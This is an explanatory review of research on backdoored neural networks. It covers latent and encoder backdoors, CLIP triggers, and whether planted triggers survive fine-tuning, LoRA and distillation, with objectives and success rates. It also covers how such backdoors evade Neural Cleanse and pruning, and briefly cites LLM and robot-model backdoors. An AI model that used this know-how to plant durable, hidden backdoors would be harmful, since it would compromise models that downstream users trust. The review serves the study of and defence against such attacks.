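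Super-fine-tuning, the team's schedule of alternating high and low learning rates, left no sign of the trigger's effect on CIFAR-10 and kept clean accuracy at 93.6%. On German road signs, it reduced the attack's success rate to 8.8% after one epoch. A classifier that ignores the trigger would score about 2% there if the 43 classes were equally common, so a small effect may still have been present at that point.

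These figures can't be compared directly with the Swedish ones, because Sha and colleagues measured whether stamped pictures still go to a common class. Their success rates are therefore a poor measure of how many errors the trigger causes overall. If the trigger makes the student confuse a cat with a dog and a ship with a lorry, both mistakes reduce accuracy, but at most one counts towards the success rate.

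In newer work, Jin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network to label satellite pictures with a fixed pattern of random noise or waves as "parking lot". They then fine-tuned every layer on other satellite pictures in 45 classes. Both patterns could reach high success rates before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. The new classes also included parking lots, so the loss of the target class can't explain this result. Changes to the layers must have caused much of it. Unlike the BadNets patch, though, these patterns are faint and can cover the whole picture.

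Their experiments also contain some evidence on general damage in more recent models. One of the earlier attacks they tested, NeuBA, has no target label. It ties a trigger to internal activations, and its success rate is simply the share of stamped pictures that the student gets wrong. Comparing this with the student's errors on clean pictures shows how many errors the trigger adds:

| Student, all layers updated | Task | Errors on clean pictures | Errors on stamped pictures |
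|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | Tissue | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial photographs | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| CLIP | Tissue | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| CLIP | Aerial photographs | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2 | Tissue | 0.9% | 2.0% |

CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2 is a large image model trained without labels. The trigger raised the error rate by about one percentage point on DINOv2 and by less than half a point everywhere else. The attack relies on some layers staying frozen, and no layers stayed frozen in these tests.

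NeuBA isn't a conventional backdoor, but its designers meant it to survive transfer to new tasks, so a plain patch would probably not do better. Updating every layer can therefore remove both the trigger's general damage and its control over the target. For a plain patch with frozen layers, the Swedish experiment still seems to be the most direct measurement, although its network is much smaller and older than CLIP or DINOv2.

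### When the target carries over

The backdoor should survive if the user keeps the classification layer instead of replacing it. Suppose a user adds two classes to a ten-class model, keeps the weights for the ten old classes, and trains only the weights for the new ones. The trigger unit from the toy example still adds 12 to the target's lead over the correct old label. The unit's weights towards the two new classes are small and random, so the backdoor should also work on pictures of those classes.

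A conventional backdoor may also keep its target if the new task includes a similar class. When Min and colleagues mapped a blended backdoor planted at a low poisoning rate, stamped pictures had nearly the same representations as clean pictures of the target class. This differs from the assumption so far that stamped pictures activate separate trigger units. If a user froze the layers of such a network, the new classification layer would treat a stamped picture as it treats pictures resembling the old target. A backdoor that made a network classify stamped US stop signs as speed-limit signs might then make it classify stamped Swedish signs as prohibitory signs, the group that includes speed limits. This is an inference from the maps, and the Swedish experiment can't confirm it if the transferred network had no single target.

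CLIP can work without a trained classification layer at all. As *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) explains, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". A text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image encoder turns the picture into another. The model chooses the class c with the highest value of

cos(image vector, text vector of c)

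where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. To change the classes, the user only has to write new captions.

Suppose an attacker has trained the image encoder so that the trigger moves any picture's vector towards the vector for "dog". The trigger will then favour "dog" in every task that includes dogs, whatever the other classes are. The researchers also note that users typically freeze CLIP's encoder when they build it into larger systems, so there may be no later training to disturb the backdoor. The trigger is tied to a position in the representation rather than an output label, but in CLIP a caption can turn that position into a label at any time.

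*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that survived fine-tuning in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After fine-tuning on new tasks, the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time, while performance without the trigger often recovered to over 90%. The researchers conclude that the backdoor lies in deeper representations that fine-tuning doesn't overwrite. Another likely reason is that a robot arm makes the same kinds of movement in its new tasks as in its old ones, so the user has less reason to replace the output layer. The result is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would survive in an image classifier with new classes.

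In knowledge distillation, the user trains a new, often smaller, network to imitate a teacher's outputs. Unlike in transfer learning, this student copies none of the teacher's weights but can keep all its classes, including the backdoor's target label. In *BackWeak* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor with a plain 5 × 5 white patch in a ResNet-34 teacher by fine-tuning it at a low learning rate. They then used CIFAR-10 to distil the teacher into MobileNet-V2 students, which have a different architecture. The backdoor carried over with several distillation methods and without a significant loss of clean accuracy, although the patch was slightly less successful than the researchers' optimised trigger.

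## How does a trigger tied to internal features differ from one tied to a label?

A trigger tied to a label loses its target when transfer learning removes that label. The latent backdoor, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this problem. The attacker stamps the trigger onto the picture with the same fixed mask and formula as in the standard attack. The trigger is a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the picture, or about 31 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

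In a conventional backdoor, the network learns to assign one of its own labels to pictures stamped with the square. In a latent backdoor, the earlier layers learn to represent stamped pictures as if they showed a particular person or object, which need not be one of the network's classes. If a user later builds a student model that includes that person or object as a class and leaves those layers unchanged, the student will usually put stamped pictures in that class. In the tests so far, the attack failed when the user retrained those layers.

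### The trigger's appearance and what it is tied to

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, apply the same idea to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector and has no classification layer of its own. Their trigger is a plain white square, which looks just like a conventional one. How a trigger looks and what it is tied to are separate choices:

| How the trigger appears | Tied to an output label | Tied to an internal representation |
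|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Gu and colleagues' yellow square | Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, Jia and colleagues' encoder backdoor |
| Fixed pattern blended over the whole picture | Blended attack | Possible in principle |
| Change that depends on the picture | WaNet, input-aware attacks, a style such as sunset light | Possible in principle |

Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which can refer to either the trigger or what the trigger is tied to. Suppose an attacker gives some training pictures the orange light of a sunset and relabels them all as "dog". The trigger is a feature of the picture and, as with WaNet, no single mask and pattern can produce it. But the network learns to connect the light with an output label, so this is a conventional backdoor. In a latent backdoor, the "feature" is the internal representation that the trigger produces.

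A trigger made of a natural feature may help a backdoor last, but for a different reason. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that follow a rule some clean pictures also satisfy. The parts of the network that carry such a backdoor are about as active on clean pictures as ordinary parts, whereas those that carry a conventional backdoor are nearly inactive. In one test, the backdoor survived knowledge distillation on clean pictures, but the attack success rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the target class from those pictures.

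### The training objective

The attacker in the latent attack needs some clean pictures of the target, such as an employee who will use a future face recognition system, and pictures of other people. Yao and colleagues train the teacher to minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ · D(F(A(x, m, Δ)), φ)

over these pictures. The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean picture x with its correct label y. In the second, A(x, m, Δ) is the stamped picture and F gives its representation at a chosen layer, Kₜ. The vector φ stands for the target's usual representation at that layer, and D is the mean squared difference between the two. The constant λ sets how much this match counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

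Yao and colleagues define φ as the vector with the smallest total distance from the representations of the clean target photographs. If distance is measured as the mean squared difference, φ is the average of those representations. For example, if layer Kₜ had only two units and two photographs of the employee produced (2, 6) and (4, 6), φ would be (3, 6). If a stamped photograph of someone else produced (7, 2), its distance from φ would be (4² + 4²)/2 = 16. If training moved that representation to (3.2, 5.9), the distance would fall to (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025.

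The second term, which covers stamped pictures, contains no label, so the match doesn't depend on the classification layer. In the conventional objective, the corresponding term contains the target label.

Yao and colleagues use the same distance to choose the pattern Δ. They first hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels under the mask until the representations of stamped pictures are as close as possible to the target's. Then they hold the pattern fixed and train the weights to reduce the remaining distance.

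### How the student completes the link

Suppose a company copies the teacher's first Kₜ layers and trains the rest on clean photographs of its employees, including the target. The new layers learn to classify representations near φ as the target. Stamping the trigger on a photograph of anyone else also produces a representation near φ, so the model classifies that person as the target too. The backdoor's missing label comes from the company's own photographs, even though none of them contains the trigger.

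A latent backdoor's trigger relies on activations that clean photographs of the target employee also produce, so the better the student model learns to recognise the employee, the more reliably it should respond to the trigger. Training on clean pictures doesn't reinforce a conventional backdoor in this way, because they often don't activate the units that respond to its trigger.

Li (2023), one of the latent backdoor's inventors, adds in the dissertation *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* that the name of the label doesn't matter as long as the student's class contains the same person.

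Checking the teacher label by label doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the target isn't one of its labels. Li confirmed this on an infected teacher using Neural Cleanse, which searches each label for an unusually small trigger. On an infected student, which does have the target label, the search produced a trigger that looked very different from the real one. Neural Cleanse also failed to flag three classifiers built on Jia and colleagues' backdoored encoders. The classifiers' anomaly indices were 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, below the threshold of 2.

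Pruning didn't work well either. When Yao and colleagues pruned an infected student model for face recognition, the attack began to weaken only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and by the end the model had lost much of its accuracy. This would make sense if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary face recognition. Blurring the input pictures also reduced accuracy. Clean accuracy was under 65% by the time the attack's success rate fell below 20%.

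### Does closeness guarantee the same answer?

Yao and colleagues state the principle as a lemma. If the student model freezes at least the first Kₜ layers and includes the target class, the latent backdoor will work in the student "with a high probability". They argue that stamped pictures and clean target pictures have very similar representations at layer Kₜ, and that the frozen layers preserve that similarity. The later layers receive only those representations, so they should give similar answers however the user trains them. They conclude that the trigger's probability of working equals the student's probability of classifying a picture correctly.

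If the representations were identical, the answers would have to be too. But the training only makes the representations similar, and the proof doesn't establish how similar they need to be for the answers to match.

The simplest case is a student with only a classification layer after Kₜ. Let r be the representation of a clean target picture and r + e that of a stamped one, so e is the remaining gap. Let M be the margin by which the target's score beats another class's score on the clean picture, and let d be the difference between the two classes' weights. The margin on the stamped picture is then

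M + d·e

The product d·e can't be lower than −|d||e|, where the bars mean a vector's length. The target is therefore certain to stay ahead if

|d||e| < M

for every other class. If several layers follow Kₜ, the most by which they can stretch the gap replaces |d|.

A small average difference per unit can add up to a fairly large gap across a layer. Suppose layer Kₜ has 4,096 units and the mean squared difference is only 0.0001. The length of the gap is then √(4,096 × 0.0001) = 0.64. If |d| = 2, the gap can reduce the target's margin by at most 1.28, so a margin of 3 is safe. If |d| = 10, the gap could reduce the margin by up to 6.4, and another class could outscore the target.

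That is the worst case, where the gap points in the direction that reduces the margin most. A gap in a random direction would typically change the margin by only about 6.4/√4,096 = 0.1. So the attack may well succeed even when success isn't guaranteed, but the attacker can't check this when training the teacher, because M and d depend on the student.

The proof also treats the student's accuracy too simply. The attack depends on whether the student gives the target label to pictures with representations near φ, which average accuracy over all classes doesn't measure. If only the classification layer follows Kₜ, a student that correctly classifies every target picture used to compute φ will also classify φ correctly, because the region for each class is convex and so contains the average of any points inside it. With more layers after Kₜ, the region may not be convex, and the average could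 fall outside it.

Jia and colleagues tested something close to this assumption. They tied the trigger to one reference picture of a truck at a time and then trained a classifier on the frozen encoder:

| Reference picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Truck 0, classified correctly | 99.73% |
| Truck 1, misclassified | 11.64% |
| Truck 2, misclassified | 0.23% |
| All three together | 99.24% |

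The attack failed when the classifier didn't recognise the reference picture as a truck, even though the user had left the encoder unchanged. Using several reference pictures solved the problem, because the classifier only had to recognise one of them correctly.

### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the latent backdoor on four tasks. In the digit task, the teacher recognised 0 to 4 and the student recognised 5 to 9. In the road-sign task, the teacher recognised 43 classes of German signs and the student recognised 17 classes of US signs. The other two students started from the same face model; one recognised 65 new people by their faces, and the other recognised 520 people by their irises.

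| Student | Frozen layers | Target pictures the attacker had | Success rate | Success rate with one target picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| US road signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% |

The target pictures and the student's training pictures came from the same dataset but didn't overlap. The last column shows averages over 20 runs, or 16 for irises.

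These success rates come from stamped pictures outside the student's own classes. The digit student, for example, was trained to recognize only 5 to 9 but was tested on stamped pictures of 0 to 4. None of its five classes was correct, so a student that ignored the trigger might still choose the target about 20% of the time. The 46.6% for a single target picture is therefore less impressive than it looks. Chance matters much less on the other tasks, which have between 17 and 520 classes. Yao and colleagues say that stamping the student's own test pictures gave matching success rates, but they don't report the figures.

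They suggest that a single picture makes it harder to capture the target's typical representation, and that larger networks are less affected because they have more freedom to adjust their representations. This fits the poor result for digits, where the network had only four layers. BadEncoder's results for trucks suggest another possible reason, that some pictures are bad examples of their class.

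For faces, the attacker needs pictures of only a few people other than the target. Pictures of two people gave a success rate of 83.6%, and pictures of eight gave 100%.

On three tasks, students of the infected teacher were 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate on clean images than students of a clean teacher. On faces, clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8% when Yao and colleagues tied the trigger to layer 14 of the model, and to 94.0% when they tied it to layer 15. They describe clean accuracy as comparable with either teacher, which is true of the three tasks, but their conference slides show the larger drop on faces.

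### Does the pattern have to be computed?

The attacks in these experiments needed the computed pattern. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns on road signs, every success rate was below 20%. Li reports success rates below 5.5% for plain white, yellow and blue squares. A student model that ignored the trigger and spread pictures evenly across the 17 classes would put about 6% in the target class, so the plain squares probably had no effect.

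Yao and colleagues explain that a computed pattern moves stamped pictures towards the target's representation even before training, so the weights need less adjustment. With a random pattern, training may never make the stamped pictures' representation match the target's.

However, white squares worked very well in experiments by Jia and colleagues, who tied a 10 × 10 square to a single reference picture. The square covered almost 10% of each 32 × 32 pixel picture. The success rate ranged from 95.0% to 99.7% across six combinations of encoder and task.

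The larger square can't be the whole explanation, because with one of the encoders, a 5 × 5 square was enough for a task with animals and vehicles, and a 3 × 3 square for house numbers. Both cover less than 4% of the picture. Only road signs needed the 10 × 10 square. The need for a computed pattern therefore seems to come from Yao and colleagues' training method or from their smaller road-sign network. A latent backdoor can use an ordinary white square if training matches its representation to the target's.

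### Target pictures from phones and the web

An attacker is unlikely to have pictures from the same source as the victim's. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with target pictures they had collected separately:

| Student | Attacker's target pictures | Success rate | Success rate with one target picture |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| US road signs | Phone photographs of stop signs | 100% | 67.1% |
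| Irises of 8 volunteers | 5 eye crops from web portraits | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Faces of 13 politicians | 10 low-resolution web portraits | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The paper gives the number of stop-sign photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another. Volunteers photographed their own irises with their phones to train the student, and the politicians' student was trained on frames from online videos.

The attack therefore doesn't need access to the victim's data. The road-sign and face results are close to those with matching sources, which suggests that the teacher's representation stays similar when the camera and background change. The iris result is weaker evidence because it covers only eight people, so a student that ignored the trigger could choose the target about one time in eight.

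The pictures of the target in these tests came from the real world, but Yao and colleagues don't describe printing the trigger and photographing it. The results therefore don't show how well a computed pattern would work as a sticker. The pattern may be more fragile than a plain square, since blurring weakened it.

They also tried to attack people who might become important later by tying separate triggers to several politicians in one teacher. The success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets but fell to 60% with nine. They suggest that so many triggers are hard to match at once during training.

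### What happens when the user retrains the earlier layers

The lemma applies only if the student keeps the layers up to Kₜ frozen. Yao and colleagues tested this condition on the face model. They tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16 and varied how many layers the student froze. When the student's training updated any layer before Kₜ, the attack's success rate dropped to 0%. Their conference slides describe the defence as successful when the retrained layers include Kₜ itself.

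One likely reason the backdoor can fail to survive transfer learning is that only the attacker's objective keeps stamped pictures close to the target. The student's training has no such term, so it can move the target's clean pictures to a new part of the representation without moving the stamped ones. The new classification layer then learns where the clean pictures are.

This could also explain why some conventional backdoors survive full fine-tuning when the latent one didn't. In Min and colleagues' tests at low poisoning rates, the user kept the same classes and started with a classification layer that already classified stamped pictures as the target. The face student had to learn a new classification layer while its representations were changing. But the 0% figure comes from one task and one choice of Kₜ, so other latent backdoors might not disappear completely.

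An attacker could try to avoid the problem by using an earlier layer, which users are less likely to retrain. Yao and colleagues found that the attack weakened quickly as they moved to earlier layers. The earliest layer that worked well was the last convolutional layer for road signs and the first fully connected layer for the other tasks. Early convolutional layers can produce very large representations, with about 25,000 numbers in the face model, and training often failed to match them. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed, but they didn't test this.

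The user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so retraining every layer is the safest option. But in the face experiment, retraining more layers on the same 6,000 pictures lowered the student's accuracy. Yao and colleagues argue that people who rely on transfer learning rarely have enough data to avoid this. Whether accuracy falls depends on the task, though, since full fine-tuning beat last-layer training in Hergenröther and Orvieto's tests on a small dataset.

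The lemma applies only if everything the network computes up to layer Kₜ stays the same. Freezing the weights doesn't ensure this if the user adds LoRA corrections to those layers.

### The same test on an image encoder

Jia and colleagues' attack has no need for a classification layer even during the attacker's training. They start from a clean encoder and change it to satisfy three conditions:

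- Stamped pictures should produce nearly the same vector as the reference picture.
- The reference picture should keep the vector it had in the clean encoder.
- Other clean pictures should also keep their vectors.

They measure how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, and minimise

−(stamped match + λ₁ · reference match + λ₂ · clean match)

where each match is an average cosine. They then removed each condition in turn, using a task with ten classes of animals and vehicles:

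| Training objective | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three conditions | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Without the stamped match | 9.5% | 76.5% |
| Without the reference match | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Without the clean match | 9.1% | 50.1% |

A classifier on the clean encoder had an accuracy of 76.1%. The attack fails without the stamped match because nothing connects the trigger to the target. Without the clean match (the last row), the encoder becomes so poor that the user's classifier gets the reference picture wrong, and the trigger then leads to the wrong class. This gives a latent attacker another reason to keep the model accurate, besides avoiding suspicion.

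The user's classifier in these tests had two hidden layers, with 512 and 256 units. The attack still had high success rates, so several newly trained layers don't necessarily enlarge the remaining gap enough to break it. This supports the lemma in practice.

Jia and colleagues got similar results with two public encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. The attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time when they trained a classifier on the frozen encoder, and at least 99.8% of the time when CLIP classified pictures using only class captions, without further training. But some of these caption results mean little. On house numbers, CLIP's clean accuracy was about 12%, and the clean model already put 54% of stamped pictures in the target class.

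Jia and colleagues also report that their attack beat Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor on encoders, but they gave both attacks only one picture of the target, and the latent backdoor does much better with several. Sha and colleagues left the latent backdoor out of their tests because they too had found that it performed poorly.

They tested BadEncoder with and without a frozen encoder. In their main example, the attacker had trained the encoder on CIFAR-10, and the user adapted it to the task with ten classes of animals and vehicles. The attack's success rate was 99.8% when the user trained only the new classifier, but 12.7% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Jia and colleagues had measured 10.4% on the same task with a clean encoder, so fine-tuning removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

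Sha and colleagues saw the same rapid collapse in their other combinations of encoder and task. They also found BadEncoder less stable than Jia and colleagues had. When they adapted an encoder trained on the other dataset to CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was only 0.2% even with the encoder frozen, while Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5% for that combination. This may be because the user's classifier misclassified the reference picture, as happened with the second and third trucks.

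The practical threat therefore depends on how users adapt their models. Sha and colleagues regard full fine-tuning as a normal step with encoders, which would remove this backdoor without extra work. In contrast, *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* describes users of foundation models, which are large pretrained networks, as typically freezing the main network and training only small added modules. Jin and colleagues used full fine-tuning when they retested the latent backdoor in 2026.

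## Can a backdoor survive when every layer is retrained?

A backdoor can survive full fine-tuning on a new task if the attacker designs it to. In the clearest case so far, a student model still put 87% of stamped pictures in the target class after its user had retrained every layer. Jin and colleagues achieved this with a computed trigger, a training procedure designed to make the backdoor last, and pictures much like the user's. Their experiments only partly show which of these mattered most, and didn't include a plain patch in the corner.

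### Five attacks compared

Jin and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. The user's new task was to sort aerial photographs into the 45 classes of a collection called RESISC, and the target was "parking lot". The attacker and the user had different photographs from the same collection. The attacks prepare the network in different ways:

- In Poison-then-Hide, the team's own attack, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean network to imitate what a user might do, and computes a faint pattern that makes those copies answer "parking lot". The attacker then trains the network on clean and stamped photographs together, and finally suppresses the backdoor so that it doesn't show in the released model.
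- In FAB (finetuning-activated backdoor), the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning while planting the backdoor, and adjusts the weights so that the trigger works afterwards.
- In Hibernated Backdoor, the attacker makes clean and stamped pictures push the weights in similar directions, so that clean fine-tuning should strengthen the backdoor too.
- In the latent backdoor and NeuBA, the attacker ties the trigger to internal activations and relies on some layers staying frozen.

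| Attack | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison-then-Hide | 92.2% | 99.5% | 87.1% |
| FAB | 2.8% | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| NeuBA (untargeted) | 7.5% | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| Hibernated | 68.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Latent | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

All five students reached a clean accuracy of 92% to 93%. The "before" figures in the first row come from the network before the attacker suppressed the backdoor. In the released version, the success rate was 0.01%.

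NeuBA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 7.5% mostly because the student network learned its task, since any wrong answer counts as a success. Before fine-tuning, the network also got more than 92% of clean pictures wrong because it hadn't learned the new classes. After fine-tuning, its error rate was the same with and without the trigger, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

FAB's starting success rate of 97.3% has a similar problem. A network that labeled every photograph "parking lot" would have an accuracy of about 2% and a success rate of 100%, even without a trigger. FAB's clean accuracy of 2.8% is close to that, so the 97.3% may overstate how well the backdoor worked. The 22.4% after fine-tuning is more informative. A student unaffected by the trigger would score about 2%, so some of the backdoor did survive, though the result varied a lot between runs. FAB was also designed for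 language models, so it may be less suited to image models.

The latent backdoor was never active in this test, so the test can't show that fine-tuning erased it. A low success rate at the start is normal for this attack, which works only once a student model has learned the target class. But the test included no student with frozen layers, which would have shown whether the attacker had planted the backdoor successfully. In Yao and colleagues' own test, which is still the better evidence, the success rate fell to 0% when fine-tuning updated the student's earlier layers.

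Poison-then-Hide also did best when the starting network was CLIP. Its success rate after fine-tuning was 60.4%, while the other three targeted attacks stayed at about 2%. On two other tasks it had no clear lead:

| Attack | House numbers, ResNet-18 | Tissue, ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poison-then-Hide | 54.1% | 97.8% |
| Hibernated | 53.8% | 97.3% |
| FAB | 52.3% | 97.4% |

So three quite different attacks can survive full fine-tuning, at least when the new task has few classes. The house numbers have ten classes and the tissue pictures have two (tumour or no tumour).

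### Counting only the pictures that change

With so few classes, the flip rate is more informative than the ordinary success rate, because it leaves out pictures that the trigger didn't affect. With t as the target label and T(x) as the picture with the trigger, it is

flip rate = (number of pictures with y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (number of pictures with y ≠ t)

Jin and colleagues tested the latent backdoor on tissue pictures from a hospital that the student hadn't trained on. The target was "no tumour". The student's clean accuracy was 83.3%, the attack's success rate was 57.0%, and its flip rate was 1.9%. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, half of them with tumours. The 570 stamped pictures that the student labels "no tumour" could then be made up as follows:

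- 447 healthy pictures that the student labels correctly
- 114 tumours that it also misses without the trigger
- 9 tumours that it misses only with the trigger

The 57% success rate therefore comes almost entirely from healthy tissue and ordinary mistakes. The flip rates for the other attacks on ResNet-50 are much higher:

| Attack | Tissue, success rate | Tissue, flip rate | Aerial, success rate | Aerial, flip rate |
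|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9% | 71.8% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Hibernated | 88.3% | 63.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| FAB | 87.8% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Latent | 57.0% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 0.1% |

Poison-then-Hide has a very clear advantage on the aerial photographs in this table, which come from UC Merced, a different collection from the attacker's. On tissue, the flip rates of the top three attacks have margins of error between 12 and 18 points, so their order is much less certain.

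### Does the pattern matter?

Jin and colleagues planted random noise and regular waves with the same procedure as their own trigger, but fine-tuning largely erased them. It also largely erased the pattern from the latent backdoor. Only the pattern computed from simulated fine-tuning kept a high success rate, so the training procedure alone doesn't preserve every trigger.

All four triggers were faint noise added to the whole picture (x + δ), which could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A solid white patch replaces a few pixels and can change their values by as much as 255. This gives the network a much stronger signal in a much smaller area, so the failure of faint noise doesn't show that a corner patch would fail too.

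Part of the successful pattern's effect may not come from the backdoor. The attacker computes the pattern to fool networks fine-tuned from a clean starting point, so it is an adversarial pattern as well as a trigger. *BackWeak* reports this problem in ADBA, an earlier attack on distillation. In that paper's version of ADBA, the trigger sent 94% of pictures to the target class on a network with no backdoor.

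Testing the trigger on a student built from a clean teacher would show whether it works without the planted backdoor. Jin and colleagues don't report this test in any of their tables, but two of their results suggest that the backdoor matters. The attack's success after fine-tuning depended on how far they had trained the poisoned network, and it fell to zero when the user's data included clean copies of all the stamped pictures. The success of a purely adversarial pattern probably wouldn't depend so much on either.

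### Learning the real task alongside the backdoor

While Jin and colleagues were poisoning the ResNet-50 network, the trigger was already succeeding more than 90% of the time when clean accuracy on the aerial photographs was still only about 20%. They saved copies of the network at several later points and fine-tuned each one. Copies with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have a higher trigger success rate after it, with a correlation of 0.54.

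They attribute the backdoor's survival to training the network on both tasks together, which builds the backdoor from the same features that the network uses to recognise parking lots and other scenes. Fine-tuning on aerial photographs favours keeping those features because they help with the new task, which a separate trigger detector would not.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The copies with higher clean accuracy had probably also been trained more on the trigger. The success rates were already close to 100%, so they can't show whether the extra training made the backdoor stronger.

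Learning the task also isn't enough for the backdoor to survive. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% clean accuracy before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate afterwards stayed below 20%. Across its runs, higher clean accuracy went with a slightly lower attack success rate.

### How closely must the attacker guess the task?

The UC Merced result shows that the attacker doesn't need the user's own collection. The attacker had only RESISC photographs, but both collections show land from above and both have a class for parking lots. Jin and colleagues found a limit when they kept the classes the same and changed the style of the pictures. The attacker prepared the backdoor on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with the digit 2 as the target, and they then tried handwritten digits (MNIST):

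| User fine-tunes on | Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.4% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.2% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 10.4% | 0.04% |

The first two rows use the same networks. The trigger almost stopped working when only the test pictures changed, so erasure during fine-tuning can't fully explain the last row. The trigger seems to depend on the kind of picture it is added to, and having the target digit among the new classes wasn't enough to keep it working.

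The first row isn't a strict test of survival, because the user's house-number pictures included some that the attacker had also used. Jin and colleagues use this row only to confirm that the backdoor was active.

The amount of clean data seems to matter less. The success rate on house numbers was 55.3% when the attacker had 3,000 pictures and the user had about 200 times as many, and 51.8% when the attacker had 73,000.

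Whether the user has the same pictures as the attacker matters more. In another test, Jin and colleagues took the pictures that the attacker had stamped and added clean, correctly labelled copies to the user's data. The flip rate was 99.6% with no copies, 6.4% with three quarters of them and zero with all 919. With a quarter or a half, it averaged a little under 50%, but the results varied so much that some runs probably kept the backdoor while others lost it. A backdoor prepared on a popular public dataset may therefore disappear when users train on that dataset too.

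A test on a language model gives some support to the view that a backdoor lasts longer when later training still uses the features it depends on. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative, then fine-tuned the whole model on mathematics and programming. The attack's success rate on the original task fell to 67%. When they mixed clean examples of the original task into the later training, the rate returned to 100%. The result may not carry over to images.

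### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Jin and colleagues tested LoRA, which trains small corrections to the frozen weights, in only one experiment, where they transferred a ResNet-18 network to recognizing house numbers. LoRA trained 2.5% of the parameters. The student's clean accuracy was 96.2%, and Poison-then-Hide's success rate was 55.0%, nearly the same as with full fine-tuning.

That is one run of one attack on a small network, and they don't report its flip rate. It shows that a backdoor can survive LoRA, but not that backdoors usually do. This was also one of the tasks where FAB and Hibernated Backdoor did about as well under full fine-tuning, but they didn't test either with LoRA.

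A high success rate with a small trained module can also come from an attack that poisons the user's adaptation itself, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive any later training. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports a 99.8% success rate for a plain BadNets trigger planted this way in a small prompt module trained on top of a frozen CLIP model.

### Passing a backdoor on through distillation

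A student trained by distillation copies the teacher's answers but none of its weights. In the standard method, it minimises

(1 − α) · L(student, correct label) + α · τ² · KL(teacher, student)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight α sets how closely the student imitates the teacher. The temperature τ divides all the scores before the softmax, which makes small preferences easier to see. If a teacher gives two classes scores of 8 and 3, the second class has a probability of 0.7% at τ = 1 but 27% at τ = 5.

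If the user distils on clean pictures, the trigger never appears in the student's training data, so the backdoor can pass to the student only if it also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean pictures. In *BackWeak*, a backdoor triggered by a 5 × 5 white patch passed to students after the researchers had planted it in the teacher at a hundredth of the teacher's original learning rate. The patch worked on 98.5% of pictures in the teacher and on 75% to 91% in the students, depending on the distillation method. It had almost no effect on a clean teacher, so an adversarial effect can't explain the result.

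This is good evidence that a plain patch can still work as a trigger after the teacher's weights are gone. But the classes stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new task.

The way the attacker trained the teacher made a large difference. With a computed trigger and the standard distillation method, the results in *BackWeak* were:

| Attacker's learning rate | Success rate in teacher | Success rate in student |
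|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 33.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 97.4% |

The researchers suggest that a high learning rate creates a separate response to the trigger that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on clean images. A low learning rate mixes the backdoor into features that the teacher also uses for clean images, so the student learns it by imitating the teacher. This resembles Jin and colleagues' explanation for surviving fine-tuning, although the teacher's accuracy fell from 91.2% at the highest learning rate to 87.2% at the lowest one shown.

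The user's settings also affect whether the backdoor survives. The attack's success rate on the student was only 18.5% with α = 0.1, and 21.1% in a separate test with τ = 1. A user who relies more on correct labels than on the teacher therefore gets some protection.

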